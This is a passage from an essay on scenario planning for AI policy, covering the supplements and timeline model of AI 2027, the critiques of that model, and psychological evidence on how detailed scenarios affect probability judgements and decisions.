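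The model has no variable for an expulsion. In the 27 runs, the number of hidden chips is unrelated to the time needed to find them, but an expulsion increases both. The modeller should therefore add expulsion as a single event with its own yearly probability and repeat all the runs.

If inspectors always found sites with 100,000 chips within three months, the number of misses would fall from 10 to 3. But the story shows that this obvious repair doesn't help when the inspectors aren't in the country, so negotiators might do better with a clause that treats expelling them as a violation. The region contains 6 of the 27 runs, but this doesn't mean it has a 22% chance of happening, because the analyst chose the values and nobody claims that they are equally likely.

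### How *AI 2027* joins a story to numbers

The AI Futures Project published five supplements with *AI 2027*, each meant to justify something in the story:

- The compute supplement supports AI models trained with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, and hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants, by 2027.
- The timelines supplement supports superhuman coding ability in 2027.
- The takeoff supplement supports a step from there to general superintelligence in about a year.
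- The supplement on AI goals discusses what such systems might end up wanting.
- The security supplement supports the theft of models and the leaking of algorithmic secrets.

Readers can check some of these numbers without accepting the rest of the scenario. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 1,000 times as much is 2.1 × 10²⁸. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025, it will reach the supplement's figure around November 2027, only just in time.

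The timelines supplement has had the most criticism. For *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) went through the model's roughly 300 lines of code. Much of the critique concerns the "superexponential" curve for AI's time horizon, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long a person would take.

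If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 39 months, 20 take 53, and infinitely many take 60. At a constant six months each, 20 doublings would take 120 months. The assumed shape of the superexponential curve therefore largely determines the date, and AI needing a thousand more doublings instead of 20 would delay it by only about seven months.

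*The practical value of flawed models*, a friendly response to the critique, also calls the use of the curve unjustified. Its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, but still defends using imperfect models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. The model's makers say it is the least bad one available. Even if it is, it can still be too weak to support a particular year.

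The makers released an updated model in June 2025, two months after the story was published. titotal says the update answers some of the objections but not most of them. In story-and-simulation, the writers would then have used the new results to redraft the story. The supplements were meant to show that the published story was plausible, which takes less evidence than showing that its dates were the most likely.

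In early 2026 the scenario's authors graded its predictions for 2025 and found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, a milestone predicted for 24 months after publication would arrive after about 37 months. The delay would have mattered little to a government that had prepared for the events, but a government that had tied a law to the predicted dates might have acted a year early.

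### Do scenarios improve judgement?

Detailed scenarios can make people worse at estimating probabilities. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to consider scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Splitting broad possibilities into more specific ones raised the experts' estimates so much that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more susceptible to this effect.

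An official could easily make the same mistake about a compute treaty. They might give it a 20% chance of collapsing, but if asked separately about collapse through theft, an expulsion of inspectors, a war or a hostile new president, they might say 10% for each, which adds up to 40%.

But scenarios can also reduce overconfidence. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. The two findings are compatible because scenarios may help people see more possible outcomes while leading them to overestimate how likely each one is.

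*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) looked at decisions instead of probabilities. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a lot of uncertainty. All of them used a decision tool to explore a large set of options, but the tool was built around scenarios for some and forecasts for others. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because it paid more attention to the worst futures. This is good evidence that scenarios change choices, though whether they improve them depends on how much the decision-maker should worry about the worst case. The result also may not apply to negotiating a treaty, which is quite different from recommending a fishing strategy.

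Scenario discovery has had some user tests. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, ran two experiments and interviewed decision-makers. Users preferred more accurate scenarios, which suggests that coverage and density measure something people care about, but this preference doesn't show that users made better decisions.

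### Writing many competing scenarios

The AI Futures Project wants other people to write many competing scenarios, some predicting what will happen and others recommending what to do. It argues that most rival plans for AI exist only in the abstract, so nobody has seen their trade-offs or the contradictions that appear when someone works through a plan from start to finish. It is considering cash prizes for follow-up research.

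Climate research supports the call for more scenarios. In *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration*, Trutnevyte, Guivarch and colleagues (2016) warn that studies with only a few scenarios miss some of the uncertainties. Six yes-or-no questions, such as whether Beijing admits American chips or whether a treaty survives an election, produce 64 combinations. Writing a long story for each is impractical, but scenario discovery could show which combinations make a policy fail. In *A "Scope, Simulation and Story" approach to identify future spatial development scenarios*, Roman, Kwakkel and colleagues (2025) propose a similar order for spatial planning, with the modelling before the writing.

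Scenarios for competing policies are only comparable if they assume similarly favourable conditions. In *AI 2040*, America makes only good choices. A rival plan in which America makes ordinary choices would look worse for that reason alone. Writers could agree on a list of events, such as a stolen model, an expulsion of inspectors and a war over Taiwan, and test every policy against all of them. Modellers already do this when they run each policy in the same set of futures.

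The main objection is that vivid detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. A plot with ten steps that each have an 80% chance, given the steps before, has only an 11% chance of happening in full. Readers often overestimate that chance. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, about three times the first group's 0.14%.

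Withholding probabilities, as the IPCC did with its 40 scenarios, avoids false precision but leaves readers to supply their own. Adding more scenarios could make the problem worse, given Tetlock's result. A simple precaution is to have readers assign a probability to every scenario in a set and to "something else", with the total equal to 100%. Someone who had given 40% to each of three incompatible endings would then have to lower at least one of them.
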